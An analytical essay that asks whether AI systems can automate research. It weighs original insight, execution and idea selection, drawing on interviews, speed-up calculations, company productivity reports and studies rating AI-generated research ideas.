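Designing a neural network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, was work that took original insight, and people who designed good architectures became famous. The 2015 paper on residual networks, which added connections that let a signal skip over layers, is among the most cited in any science. *Exploring the Intersection between Neural Architecture Search and Continual Learning* (2022) describes experts finding architectures through "educated intuition" and tedious trial and error. Researchers later wrote programs to find architectures automatically.

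Hyperparameter search laid the groundwork. Hyperparameters are settings that a researcher fixes before training, such as the step size for each adjustment to the model. A program can try many combinations and keep the best one, and few reviewers would regard a better step size as a contribution. Neural architecture search extends this to the design of the network. A researcher defines the set of designs the program may consider, called the search space, an algorithm for searching it, and a way to estimate how good each design is. If a network has ten layers and the researcher allows five options for each, the space contains 5¹⁰ designs, nearly ten million.

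White, Safari and colleagues (2023) report in *Neural Architecture Search* that the programs beat the best human designs on many tasks. They also report that over 1,000 papers on the method had appeared since 2020, so automating this kind of research created a new research topic.

Several studies then examined how much the search itself contributed. Li and Talwalkar's *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) treats architecture search as a specialised form of hyperparameter search and compares it with picking designs at random. On two standard tests, random search that stopped unpromising runs early did at least as well as ENAS, then a leading method. A version that shared trained parameters between designs did better still, and set a new record for the field on one of the tests. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) explains that random search drew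 from search spaces that researchers already knew contained good designs. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) adds that many papers in the area had avoided comparing their methods with random choice at all.

These findings favour the academics' argument. Much of the insight was in the search space, which people had designed, and the automated part was closer to labour than it looked. Later work tried to automate the design of the search space too. *AutoSpace* (2021) searches a very large space for a promising region, then runs an ordinary architecture search inside it. A person still has to define the very large space, so the human choice moved up a level.

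A sceptic could reply that academics counted designing an architecture as an original contribution when a person did it, but called it "search" when a program did. If they always do this, the claim that machines only do the labour is true by definition, and no machine achievement could refute it. Architecture search doesn't quite prove that they do, because academics still recognised people as designers. A team of researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2017. But academics who want the claim to be testable should be able to name, in advance, a machine-made result that they would accept as more than search.

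Narayanan comes close to doing so. He imagines a company announcing that its AI has built its own successor, and describes two extremes of what that could mean. At one extreme, a language model produced many ideas for tweaks to the architecture or the training data, and software tested them and kept the ones that worked, which Narayanan calls "just glorified hyperparameter search". At the other, AI has replaced the creativity of the entire research community, hundreds of thousands of people. That is a demanding standard, and there are many possibilities between the two.

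The comparison with hyperparameter search also slightly understates the value of the tweaks. In the older programs, a person lists the options or writes rules that generate them. A language model can suggest a change that nobody had listed, and if it works, someone may learn something from it. Both procedures use a score to measure success. Narayanan expects machines to do best where such a score exists, and he regards creativity as the clearest case of a task without one.

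### Whether a tool can have ideas

Some experts in Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* compare AI to a microscope, a comparison that works best for execution. Biologists choose where to point a microscope, but current AI systems also suggest what to study, and some academics notice the difference. Julian Togelius, a professor of computer science at New York University, told Undark that what developers call AI scientists, systems that carry a project from hypothesis to paper, make him a little uneasy because "hey, this is what I do". He was referring to generating hypotheses and reading the literature, not debugging.

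Karu Sankaralingam, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thinks that a person and an AI together are the best source of new research directions. In the Croatian news site Zimo's account of the Nature interviews, he says he spends an enormous amount of time thinking about the prompt. If a good hypothesis comes from that exchange, the prompt and the model both deserve some credit. The argument that automating research means automating original insight does not account for shared ideas, because it assumes that the original contribution comes from either the researcher or the tool.

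Until recently, people still decided where to look and what to show in nearly every demonstration of an AI scientist, as *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) points out. Developers gave the system a subfield, a starting paper or a goal, and then selected the best output for submission. In the 2026 experiment, the system formulated its own questions, and all five runs got from a question to a reviewed and revised paper with computation on a laptop. The researchers still chose the general setting of technology applied to problems in society, and a finished paper is little evidence that its question was good. But a professor who suggests a broad area and lets a student find the question would not usually call the student a tool.

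### How original the contribution has to be

The fourth step leaves open what kind of originality a machine would have to show. Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style or set of rules, which she called a conceptual space. Transformational creativity changes the rules, allowing ideas that were impossible under the old ones.

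The historian Thomas Kuhn had drawn a related distinction in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In what he called normal science, researchers solve puzzles within a shared paradigm, a set of accepted achievements from which they learn which problems are worth solving and what a solution looks like. Most scientists do this for their whole careers. Occasionally, results that the paradigm can't explain accumulate, and the community moves to a new paradigm.

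| What the researcher does | Boden's kind of creativity | In Kuhn's terms | Machine learning example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombines known ideas | Combinational | Normal science | Reusing old training examples, with a selection signal borrowed from another method |
| Extends a framework | Exploratory | Normal science | Dual-AC's extension of known mathematics from one step to several |
| Replaces a framework | Transformational | A revolution, if the community follows | Letting networks learn the image features that researchers used to design by hand |

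The match in the last row is loose, because dropping a single assumption can transform a small conceptual space without causing a revolution in the field.

Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. Reviewers and thesis examiners ask for the second. A language model is trained on far more text than any student reads, so it may repeat an old idea that neither it nor its user recognises as old. But it can also produce an idea of the second kind. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that The AI Scientist, a system by the Japanese company Sakana AI and two universities, wrote hundreds of machine learning papers in a week, and that a human researcher later pursued and published one of its more creative ideas independently. Jeff Clune, who pointed out the similarity, helped develop the system and so has an interest in its success, and one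 such idea among hundreds of papers may be partly luck. Still, the researcher thought the idea was worth working on without knowing that the system had produced it.

Academics who doubt that AI can do research often have original insight in mind, the last row of the table. Even *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), by the developers of The AI Scientist, calls it unclear how far AI can produce ideas that "resemble great conceptual leaps in science". Undark cites two studies of older models. One concluded that ChatGPT-4 could make only incremental discoveries, and in the other, published in *Science Immunology*, chatbots failed to come up with insightful hypotheses about vaccines.

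Academics should be careful about dismissing work as "incremental", because the word describes most of what they publish. Raffel writes that most projects end with results that are promising but not groundbreaking, and that researchers publish them anyway because they have spent a year on them. He calls these "messy middle" papers. Suppose that a conference accepts 5,000 papers and that 50 of them, a generous number, change how other people think about a problem. If research had to produce such a change, the other 4,950 papers would not count as research, and neither would most of the theses built on them. Kuhn would not have accepted that standard, since he saw normal science as the ordinary form of research.

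The argument therefore needs a standard of originality that human papers can meet, and with that lower standard it can be tested against evidence. If a student makes an original contribution by recombining known methods in a useful new way, so does a machine that does the same. Some machines may have met this standard long ago. The British computer scientist Ross King helped to build Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast and tested them in a laboratory. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls Adam the first machine to make novel discoveries through cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment. Biologists were right not to conclude that Adam had automated biology, because a machine can make a few contributions in a narrow area without being able to do the rest of the work. King thinks that the individual components of science can already be automated and that the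 central problem now is joining them together.

### The reply that rare insights matter most

An academic can accept all this and still object that papers are the wrong thing to count. *Does AI speed up research?* illustrates the objection with a person and a robot who have each picked four apples from a tree. Their totals are equal, but the robot can't replace the person because it can reach only the low apples, and the ones left are higher up. If a few papers in each decade account for most of a field's progress, machines could write all the ordinary papers and do almost none of the valuable research.

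This argument has some merit, since the transformer mattered more to machine learning than thousands of competent papers from the same years. Narayanan argues that language models seem nowhere close to having the "Eureka moments" in which people connect apparently unrelated fields, except possibly in narrow domains. He suggests that people rework their mental representation of a problem while thinking about it or sleeping on it, and that current systems can't. He calls these hypotheses that need testing, and adds that nobody has clear tests for creativity.

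But the reply changes the claim from "AI has not automated research" to "AI has not automated the most valuable part of research". The new claim allows for degrees and leaves most academics doing work that machines might take over. The reply also assumes that the rare insights would still come without the ordinary work around them. Kuhn's account suggests they would not, because researchers notice that something is wrong only when they have precise expectations, which come from years of routine puzzle-solving. *More Than Can Be Said* (2026) cites him for the observation that progress often begins with an unexplained result or a vague sense that something is off, before anyone has stated a problem. In the invented project, this could have happened during the two weeks the student spent finding out why a rival method performed badly. If an agent had done that work, the student might have received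 a working method without learning that there was anything to explain.

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that science is a system that already improves itself, because its results give scientists better tools. He noted that scientific progress had stayed roughly steady while the number of scientists and their resources grew enormously. He attributed this partly to problems getting harder and to the growing effort of keeping up with other people's work. If research is such a collective system, any one person's or machine's insight is a smaller part of it than the four steps imply.

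Raffel hopes the field will raise the level of contribution it expects, because ordinary papers have become easy to produce and agents let a researcher try more ideas in the same time. If it does, the standard for what counts as research will rise as machines improve, much as it did when software began computing derivatives automatically. Someone comparing research in 2020 and 2030 would then have to say which standard they were using.

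The argument holds up best when people still supply everything new. If an agent did all 17 weeks of execution in the invented project, but the student thought of the selection rule, explained why it worked and noticed where it failed, it would be reasonable to call the agent a tool. If the agent found the rule, or worked out in week 14 why the first rule had failed, it would have made part of the original contribution, even though no reviewer would call the rule a conceptual leap.

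## The view that research is mostly implementation and experiment

According to the argument about original insight, execution is labour that a researcher can delegate. Other researchers, many of them at companies, see execution as the main part of research. It takes up most of a researcher's time, and in their experience a field advances about as fast as people can implement ideas and run experiments.

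They also argue that theory seldom predicts whether a machine learning method will work, so people have to build it and run it to find out. In the invented student project, the idea of keeping the old examples on which the model's output shifts most might have taken an afternoon, and dozens of people could have had the same idea and never tried it. Nobody knew whether the rule beat its three rivals until after 17 weeks of execution. People who hold this view therefore credit the finding to the execution and see the idea as a guess about where to look.

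### How eight researchers described their work in 2024

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, reports hour-long interviews he conducted for Epoch AI with eight researchers and engineers. Three worked at large industry labs or had recently left one, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Coding assistants at the time mostly completed short pieces of code, so the interviewees' comments about AI are now out of date, though their account of how they spent their time is probably less so.

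The eight researchers described a loop of forming hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Six stressed that planning and hypotheses were extremely important, but Owen concluded from their descriptions that this work takes little time of its own. All eight described engineering and debugging as slow. One estimated that debugging took about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails. Another said that people in AI who don't do engineering themselves almost always manage people who do.

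Owen then asked what would change if an AI agent could carry out well-defined experiments by itself. In his example, the agent would take an existing language model and replace its attention, the mechanism that weighs the other words in a text, with a "sparse" version that uses only some of them. It would then train the model further and measure the result. One participant said such an agent would automate 60% of their time, and four others were broadly as optimistic. The remaining three expected little or no effect, and one of them estimated the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project".

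This gap comes partly from the participants' different jobs. The one who said 60% had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, so Owen's example closely matched that work. The one who said "hours or days" found the example too simple to represent a project, and worried more about code that runs without an error message but gives wrong results. Owen suggests that the most pessimistic participants may have expected about as much AI progress as the others, but doubted that it would help them.

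Two of the eight predicted that within five years agents would implement code and experiments from plain descriptions. The other six mostly expected better assistants. Two years later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that staff at leading AI companies hand core research tasks to teams of AI systems and that some hand over all their coding. At least for company staff, the first two predictions were closer to the truth, though even those two expected this change to take longer.

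### How much faster a project would go

Automating 60% of somebody's work does not make that person's projects 60% shorter in every case, and it cannot make them ten times faster, because the remaining 40% still takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Suppose that a share *p* of a project's time goes into work that AI speeds up by a factor *s*, and the rest stays the same. Then

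speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The first term in the brackets is the time that doesn't change, and the second is the time the faster part still takes. If an agent did 60% of the work instantly, the project would go 2.5 times as fast. If "hours or days" means three of a project's 60 working days, the agent could make the project at most about 5% faster.

In the invented project, ideation takes 3 of the 20 weeks and execution takes 17, so *p* is 0.85. If all execution became ten times faster, it would take 1.7 weeks and the whole project would take 4.7, a 4.3-fold speed-up. If execution took no time, the three weeks of ideation would remain, so the maximum speed-up is 20 divided by 3, or 6.7-fold.

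If agents did all of the execution, they would have automated 85% of the research by hours and none of it by the insight standard. People who apply the two standards could still agree on every fact about the project, including that the student now finishes it in under five weeks.

The formula assumes that ideation takes as long as before, that every kind of execution speeds up equally, and that nobody spends extra time checking the agent's work. Four of Owen's participants worried about checking time, since inspecting unreliable code can take as much time as the agent saves. If the student needed one more week for checking, the project would take 5.7 weeks, a 3.5-fold speed-up.

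Time spent waiting for computers matters more. An agent can write a training script in minutes, but the model trains no faster than the hardware allows. If 3 of the 17 weeks of execution are spent waiting for graphics processors, only the other 14 can shrink.

| Invented scenario | Weeks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | 20 | 1 |
| All execution ten times faster | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| All execution takes no time | 3 | 6.7 |
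| Labour ten times faster, three weeks of waiting remain | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Labour takes no time, three weeks of waiting remain | 6 | 3.3 |

Three weeks of waiting cut the ceiling in half. The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because it puts the stages in strict sequence, while a student can write the introduction or start another project when the processors are busy.

### Five interviews about full automation

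In March 2024, Leibowich and colleagues asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about waiting time. Their answers appear in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The interviewees imagined that each employee at their company was replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills and 30 times the speed of thought, which amounts to 900 times as much thinking. Computing power for experiments would keep growing only at its recent rate.

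The interviewees estimated that overall AI progress would become between 2 and 20 times faster, and emphasised how uncertain they were. When asked about a large project of their own, one said it would have gone 50% faster, another said ten times faster, and a third thought eight months of work would have taken three or four weeks. Most said the main obstacle was the time experiments take to run.

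Amdahl's formula shows how differently these people must picture their work. If 900 times as much thinking makes a project only ten times faster, thinking can't shorten about a tenth of the project's original time. If it makes the project 1.5 times faster, that share is about two thirds. They worked at similar companies, so they probably disagree about how much good thinking can reduce the need for experiments. One said competent researchers already choose experiments nearly as well as possible. Others expected large savings from catching mistakes early, stopping hopeless runs and doing more at small scale.

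The interviewees said that small experiments mainly require coding time, while large ones mainly require computing. A university student who trains small models might therefore gain more from a coding agent on each project than a company team whose runs last for weeks. University groups that queue for shared processors would lose some of this advantage.

The student's results might also matter less because, as one interviewee pointed out, some techniques fail in small models but work in large ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, helped GPT-3 but may do nothing for the much smaller GPT-2. A thousand quick experiments on small models could all wrongly suggest that such a technique doesn't work.

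### What companies have measured since

The interviewees in both studies were guessing about systems that did not exist. Companies have since published figures on their own staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

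There is good reason to discount such estimates. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems and their effects on work, cites its early 2025 study, in which people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. Estimated gains have generally been larger in surveys than in field experiments.

Anthropic also runs an objective test in which it gives each new model the code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. In May 2025 its model averaged a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 a newer model averaged about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs will become 52 times faster, but it does show how quickly agents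 have improved at work that takes up many weeks of a PhD.

In August 2026, OpenAI's active experimenters ran more experiments per person than in any month since its records began in January 2025. The company's computing power had also grown, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents. Staff now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding its sessions for helping researchers fix their experiments. OpenAI says it is uncertain how measures such as the amount of code relate to research progress.

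Execution still takes human work, even at these companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. None of the figures come from university groups, whose members have less computing power and fewer colleagues to catch an agent's mistakes. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard tests of AI systems mainly cover software engineering and barely measure the ability to find and rank research ideas. They suggest that companies record how researchers divide their time. Those records would replace the invented weeks in the table above.

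### Ideas that come from running experiments

Owen's participants described ideation as mixed in with implementation and experiment, whereas the calculation so far has treated it as a three-week block at the start. Someone implementing an experiment runs into a bug or a strange result, forms a hypothesis about the cause and designs a smaller experiment to check it. Sometimes the strange result is relevant to the original question. One participant described noticing "something funny" in a big model and then reducing it to the simplest example that still showed it.

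The same participant doubted that handing over the implementation of anything truly new would help. A researcher has to make many small decisions while writing the code, and someone who hasn't made them will struggle to work out why the results look wrong. Another participant asked what a researcher should conclude when an agent tries a new architecture and reports failure. The architecture may be bad or the agent may have made a mistake, and a person who wrote the code would have some idea which.

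Execution can also show that the question was wrong. One researcher interviewed by Forethought wanted to count it as a kind of bug when someone who is confused about a question runs an experiment anyway and realises from the results that the question was misguided. In such cases, running the experiment helps formulate the problem in a way that reading and talking had not.

The clearest documented case is a project Anthropic published in April 2026, in which its agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score ran from zero, the weak supervisor's performance alone, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with other agents working in parallel and revised their approach. They reached 97% after 800 hours of combined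 work and used about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had reached about 23% in roughly a week.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that the company sells. The comparison is also uneven, since two people working for a week put in far fewer than 800 hours. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, reacting to earlier results. People could not have supplied all the ideas and left only the execution to the agents, because many of the ideas did not exist until the first experiments had finished. *When AI builds itself* does not trace which result led to which hypothesis, so it's impossible to say how much of the score came from unexpected results and how much from trying many obvious options quickly.

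Suppose two of the student project's 17 weeks of execution were spent thinking about why the first selection rule failed and what to try next. Ideation then takes five weeks. If the remaining 15 weeks go ten times faster, the project takes 6.5 weeks, a 3.1-fold speed-up, and the ceiling on the speed-up drops from 6.7-fold to 4-fold. If the agent does that thinking too, the project speeds up more, but the answer under the insight standard is no longer zero. If nobody does it, the student ends up with a table of results but no second idea.

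Research can be separated into ideation and execution, at least in part. Fifteen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed made this distinction without being asked to use those words. Professors regularly give students questions to work on, and some tasks, such as cleaning up a plotting script, are clearly execution. The two are harder to separate in the middle of a project, when someone has to decide what a result means and what to do next.

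### More papers or more knowledge

Anthropic makes the strongest version of the claim that execution drives progress. It argues that paradigm-changing ideas such as the transformer come years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. It also argues that even if AI never learned to choose good problems, researchers who spent all their time setting direction while agents did the rest would each get far more done. Anthropic sells such agents, and its account fits a company that improves one kind of system better than it fits a university department where everybody studies something different.

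Academics reply that carrying out weak ideas faster gives the field more papers without more knowledge. A PhD student interviewed by Field and colleagues argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are highly influential. One of Owen's participants said that choosing an uninteresting or unimportant topic determines how the rest of the project will go, however good the engineering is.

The reply is right about any single project, but its conclusion doesn't follow for a career. The student who needs 20 weeks per project finishes 2.6 a year, and one who needs 4.7 weeks finishes 11. Suppose one project in 20 gives other researchers something they build on. The student would have such a success about every eight years at the old speed, which is longer than the doctorate, and more than once every two years at the new speed. For the student to produce no more good work than before, the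 success rate would have to fall from one in 20 to one in 85.

The average quality of papers might fall somewhat, because when execution is faster, people are tempted to try ideas they would once have dropped, and a student may not have 11 good questions a year. But it could also rise, because when a first test takes half a day instead of a week, the student can abandon a bad idea before it becomes a paper. Whether students do so depends partly on what hiring committees reward, and a student who needs three papers for a thesis has a reason to finish the mediocre ones too. At 4.7 weeks per project, deciding what to try would take up 64% of the student's year, up from 15%, and debugging would no longer take up most of the doctorate.

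A better version of the academics' reply is that readers have limited time. If everyone's output quadruples and the share of good papers stays at one in 20, four times as much good work exists, but someone who has time to read 50 papers a year still finds only two or three good ones unless the sorting improves too. Anthropic has already run into this problem internally. Human code review has become a bottleneck, and staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than they can pursue.

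## The view that choosing and judging ideas is the scarce part

A company whose staff have more ideas than they can pursue lacks a reliable way to tell which ones deserve the time. Some researchers think choosing among ideas has always been the hard part of research. In their view, anyone who follows the literature can list twenty plausible projects in an afternoon, and strong researchers differ from weak ones mainly in their judgement. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's own researchers and engineers, makes a similar claim about science in general, that most scientists "have no shortage of ideas" but struggle to know which ones to pursue.

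Choosing the question is part of the same skill. Anthropic (2026) describes First Proof, a set of research problems that mathematicians kept unpublished so they could test AI systems on them. Its organisers point out that modern researchers spend most of their effort working out what the question is, rather than solving well-specified problems.

### A different obstacle and a different test

This view and the argument about original insight both leave the labour to machines, but they predict different failures. If insight is scarce, a machine should fail to produce anything new, which can be tested by asking it for ideas and checking whether any are new. If judgement is scarce, the machine should produce plenty of ideas, some of them good, but be unable to tell which ones are good. To test that, somebody has to rank the ideas before anyone has tried them, carry them all out and compare the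 results with the ranking.

The invented student project shows how much judgement could help. Suppose the student has 100 ideas, five of which would lead to something other researchers build on, and without faster execution has time to try 2.6 a year. Picking at random gives one success about every eight years, as before. Now suppose the student can judge ideas well enough to approve 70% of the good ones and only 30% of the weak ones. On average, that lets through 3.5 good ideas and 28.5 weak ones, so about 11% of the approved ideas are good and a success comes about every three and a half years. If an AI system adds another 100 ideas with the same mixture, the student gains nothing, because 11% of the approved ideas are still good and the student still has time for only 2.6 a year.

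People who see execution as the main part of research can reply that the student should try everything. A first test of all 100 ideas would take almost two years at a week each, but only ten weeks at half a day each. Judgement therefore matters most where tests are expensive, as in drug research or the training of large models, and less where an agent can run a small version overnight. Even with quick tests, somebody still has to decide whether a disappointing first result is a reason to drop the idea.

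Google DeepMind describes a small test that compared a scientist's choices with a machine's. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. He chose two, based on the literature and his own long experience, and the company's hypothesis-generating agent, Co-Scientist, chose three. In experiments on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's three blocked the scarring. This is some evidence against the view that machines supply ideas and people supply judgement. But the test covered only five drugs. If two of the five were going to work, dividing them at random would have put both on the agent's list three times in ten. Google DeepMind also makes the agent and chose which case to describe.

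### Rating ideas that nobody has tried

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University ran the best-known experiment on machine learning ideas alone, described in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing (machine learning on text), and 49 each wrote a proposal on one of seven topics. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, retrieved related papers, generated thousands of ideas and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. Then 79 experts rated the proposals without knowing which a person had written.

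The experts gave the AI proposals 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The human proposals scored slightly higher for feasibility, 6.61 against 6.34, but that gap could easily be due to chance. The novelty result counts against the strongest form of the insight view, that a language model can't come up with anything experts find new. The human proposals were probably weaker than they could have been, because people are unlikely to produce their best ideas in a paid task on a set topic.

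Choosing among the AI's ideas was harder than producing them. Proposals that one of the researchers picked by hand from the system's top-ranked ones had an average overall score of 5.34, compared with 4.85 for the system's own picks and 4.68 for the human proposals. The best automated ranker agreed with the expert reviewers only about 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, but the experts agreed with one another only about 56% of the time. The system also repeated many ideas, and only about 200 of 4,000 on one topic were distinct.

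Rating a proposal means guessing how the project would turn out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 experts carry out human and AI proposals, spending over 100 hours on each, and write up the results in four pages. Other experts reviewed the write-ups blind. Scores fell after execution, significantly more for the AI proposals than for the human ones, and the AI's lead disappeared or reversed. Experienced researchers had overrated the AI ideas when they read only the proposals.

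Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, found another reason to distrust high novelty scores. They asked 13 experts to assume that each of 50 AI-generated research documents was plagiarised and to look for its source. The experts judged that 24% either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work, and the original papers' authors confirmed those cases. Automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate for finding them. Reviewers who aren't looking for a source may rate an old idea as new because they haven't seen it before, which is also a failure of judgement. Human proposals would probably contain some old ideas too if experts searched them as hard.

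### Scientists rate ideas drawn from their own papers

A much larger study of working scientists' judgement did not cover machine learning. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-generated hypotheses. They left out the preprint server that most machine learning researchers use, because its text makes up so much of language models' training data and most of its papers don't test hypotheses in the classical sense.

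For each paper, Bao and colleagues used a language model to extract the scientific puzzle and its background, and discarded any extract that revealed the paper's hypothesis. They then had 26 models propose hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Each author received five of these to rate for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and whether the author would want to adopt them. After excluding careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

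The average ratings were in the middle of the scale. When deciding which ideas to adopt, scientists weighted an idea's probability of being true roughly two and a half times as heavily as its novelty. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own hypotheses, even though they rated those ideas as less novel. This preference may have been sound, since they had chosen their hypotheses for good reasons, or it may have been favouritism. Bao and colleagues can't tell which, because nobody tested the hypotheses.

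The models rarely proposed null hypotheses, which claim that one thing has no effect on another. People don't propose them often either, but every model did so less often. A null hypothesis is interesting only when readers expect an effect, so proposing a good one requires knowing what the field takes for granted. NeurIPS reviewers ask for the same thing in "Negative Results" papers.

Bao and colleagues also tested three models as judges, giving them the same instructions as the human authors. The correlation between the models' ratings and the authors' never exceeded 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models' ratings clustered just above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores made little difference. Established novelty measures and leading automated judges did about as well as chance at identifying which of two ideas an author had rated as more novel.

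### Recovering the decisions behind 152 papers

In machine learning itself, *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on 152 of the papers that ICLR 2026 chose for talks. (The first author is Shengyun Si of the CISPA research centre in Germany, not Chenglei Si.) The agent had three separate tasks for each paper. It had to propose ideas from the paper's references and a broad direction such as "Agent Safety", plan experiments for the human authors' actual idea, and write a paper from their actual findings. The agent had no internet access, and its main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had finished training before the papers appeared.

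They scored each output against a checklist drawn from the human paper, giving each element 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. For ideas, the research problem counted for 20% of the score, the gap in earlier work for 25%, the motivation for 25% and the method for 30%. An idea that matched the problem, partly matched the gap and missed everything else would score 0.2 + 0.125, or about 0.33.

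| Task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ideas, all of them | 0.15 |
| Ideas, best match for each paper | 0.29 |
| Experiment plan | 0.36 |
| Writing the paper | 0.65 |

Even the best-matching ideas fully matched only 12% of the checklist items about the method, compared with 42% of those about the research problem. By the researchers' automated count, 78% of the agent's ideas were mainly combinations of elements from the references. In a hand-checked sample of 20, this was true of 17 of the agent's ideas and none of the human ones. A more specific research direction raised the scores. Agents also came closer to papers that analysed existing methods (0.49) than to papers that proposed benchmarks (0.18).

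Matching a human choice is probably not the right measure for ideas. Hundreds of good papers could start from the same 40 references, and the agent would score near zero for proposing any of them except the original, even a better one. Si and colleagues didn't give human researchers the same task, so it is unclear how far 0.29 is below a person's score. Two professors working from the same references would probably not match each other closely either. The score might even favor ideas that anyone could predict from the references, since they are easier to match than surprising ones.

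*SciDER* (2026) presents a system for automating data-based research and evaluates the system's ideas on a benchmark of 3,495 leading AI papers. The benchmark measures an idea's quality partly by its similarity to a target paper, and its novelty by its distance from existing literature. To score well on both, an idea must be close to the target paper but far from earlier work.

The measure is fairer for experiment plans. Once the method is fixed, there are fewer sensible ways to test it, and almost anyone would mark down a plan that leaves out the obvious rival method. The agents' score of 0.36 on plans is therefore more worrying than their 0.29. Si and colleagues found that the agents kept choosing common models and standard metrics where the human authors had designed something specific to the question. In the invented project, such an agent might report average accuracy and never measure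 which old skills the model had lost. Models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 may well do better.

The difference between 0.15 and 0.29 is the result most relevant to judgement. For a typical paper, the agent produced at least one idea much closer to the human one than its average, but it did not identify that idea itself. The idea was found using the checklist. Some of the difference is luck, because the best of several attempts always beats the average. But an agent that always picked its best idea would have gained this much without producing any new ones.

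*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) avoids matching by estimating an idea's likely impact from citations to the published papers closest to it in content. AI ideas averaged 0.387 on this scale, 21% below the 0.492 average for human papers that built on the same starting papers. The gap appeared in all 12 fields except mathematics. However, the estimate is a poor guide to any single idea, since its correlation with a paper's own citations was only 0.155 among human papers. The human papers were also projects that somebody had thought worth finishing and publishing, while the AI ideas were raw proposals.

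### Who supplies the question when scientists use AI

More than two thirds of the scientists in an OpenAI analysis used ChatGPT to generate and refine ideas, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*. The analysis covered more than 580,000 messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT in 2026, and more than half of the average user's messages were about reading and writing. The two-thirds figure includes both scientists who asked ChatGPT for a research question and those who asked it to sharpen one they already had, so it doesn't show who supplied the question.

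OpenAI also surveyed 251 scientists, who estimated that without AI, coming up with ideas would take twice as long and research programming almost three times as long. About 45% said they had to spend time checking or correcting AI's answers. Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant, warned that scientists who look to AI for ideas might crowd into popular topics. The researchers at OpenAI shared this concern.

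OpenAI has an interest in these findings. The scientists were using a free plan that OpenAI offers to 100,000 researchers in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, where it promises to keep them "in control". The scientists had applied to join, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) adds that an automated tool sorted the messages by task to protect users' privacy, and nobody checked its sorting by hand. The study had not been peer reviewed.

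Case studies give a clearer answer, though for an older model. OpenAI and outside scientists collected examples of research done with GPT-5 in 2025. In almost all of them, people defined the problem, set the strategy and judged the results, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI report suggests GPT‑5 is starting to ease scientists’ daily workloads*. GPT-5 contributed proof sketches, numerical experiments and hypotheses. The mathematician Timothy Gowers said it proved in seconds results that would have taken him an hour or more, but he already knew those problems were solvable. Knowing which problems are solvable and worth an hour's work is a fair part of research judgement.

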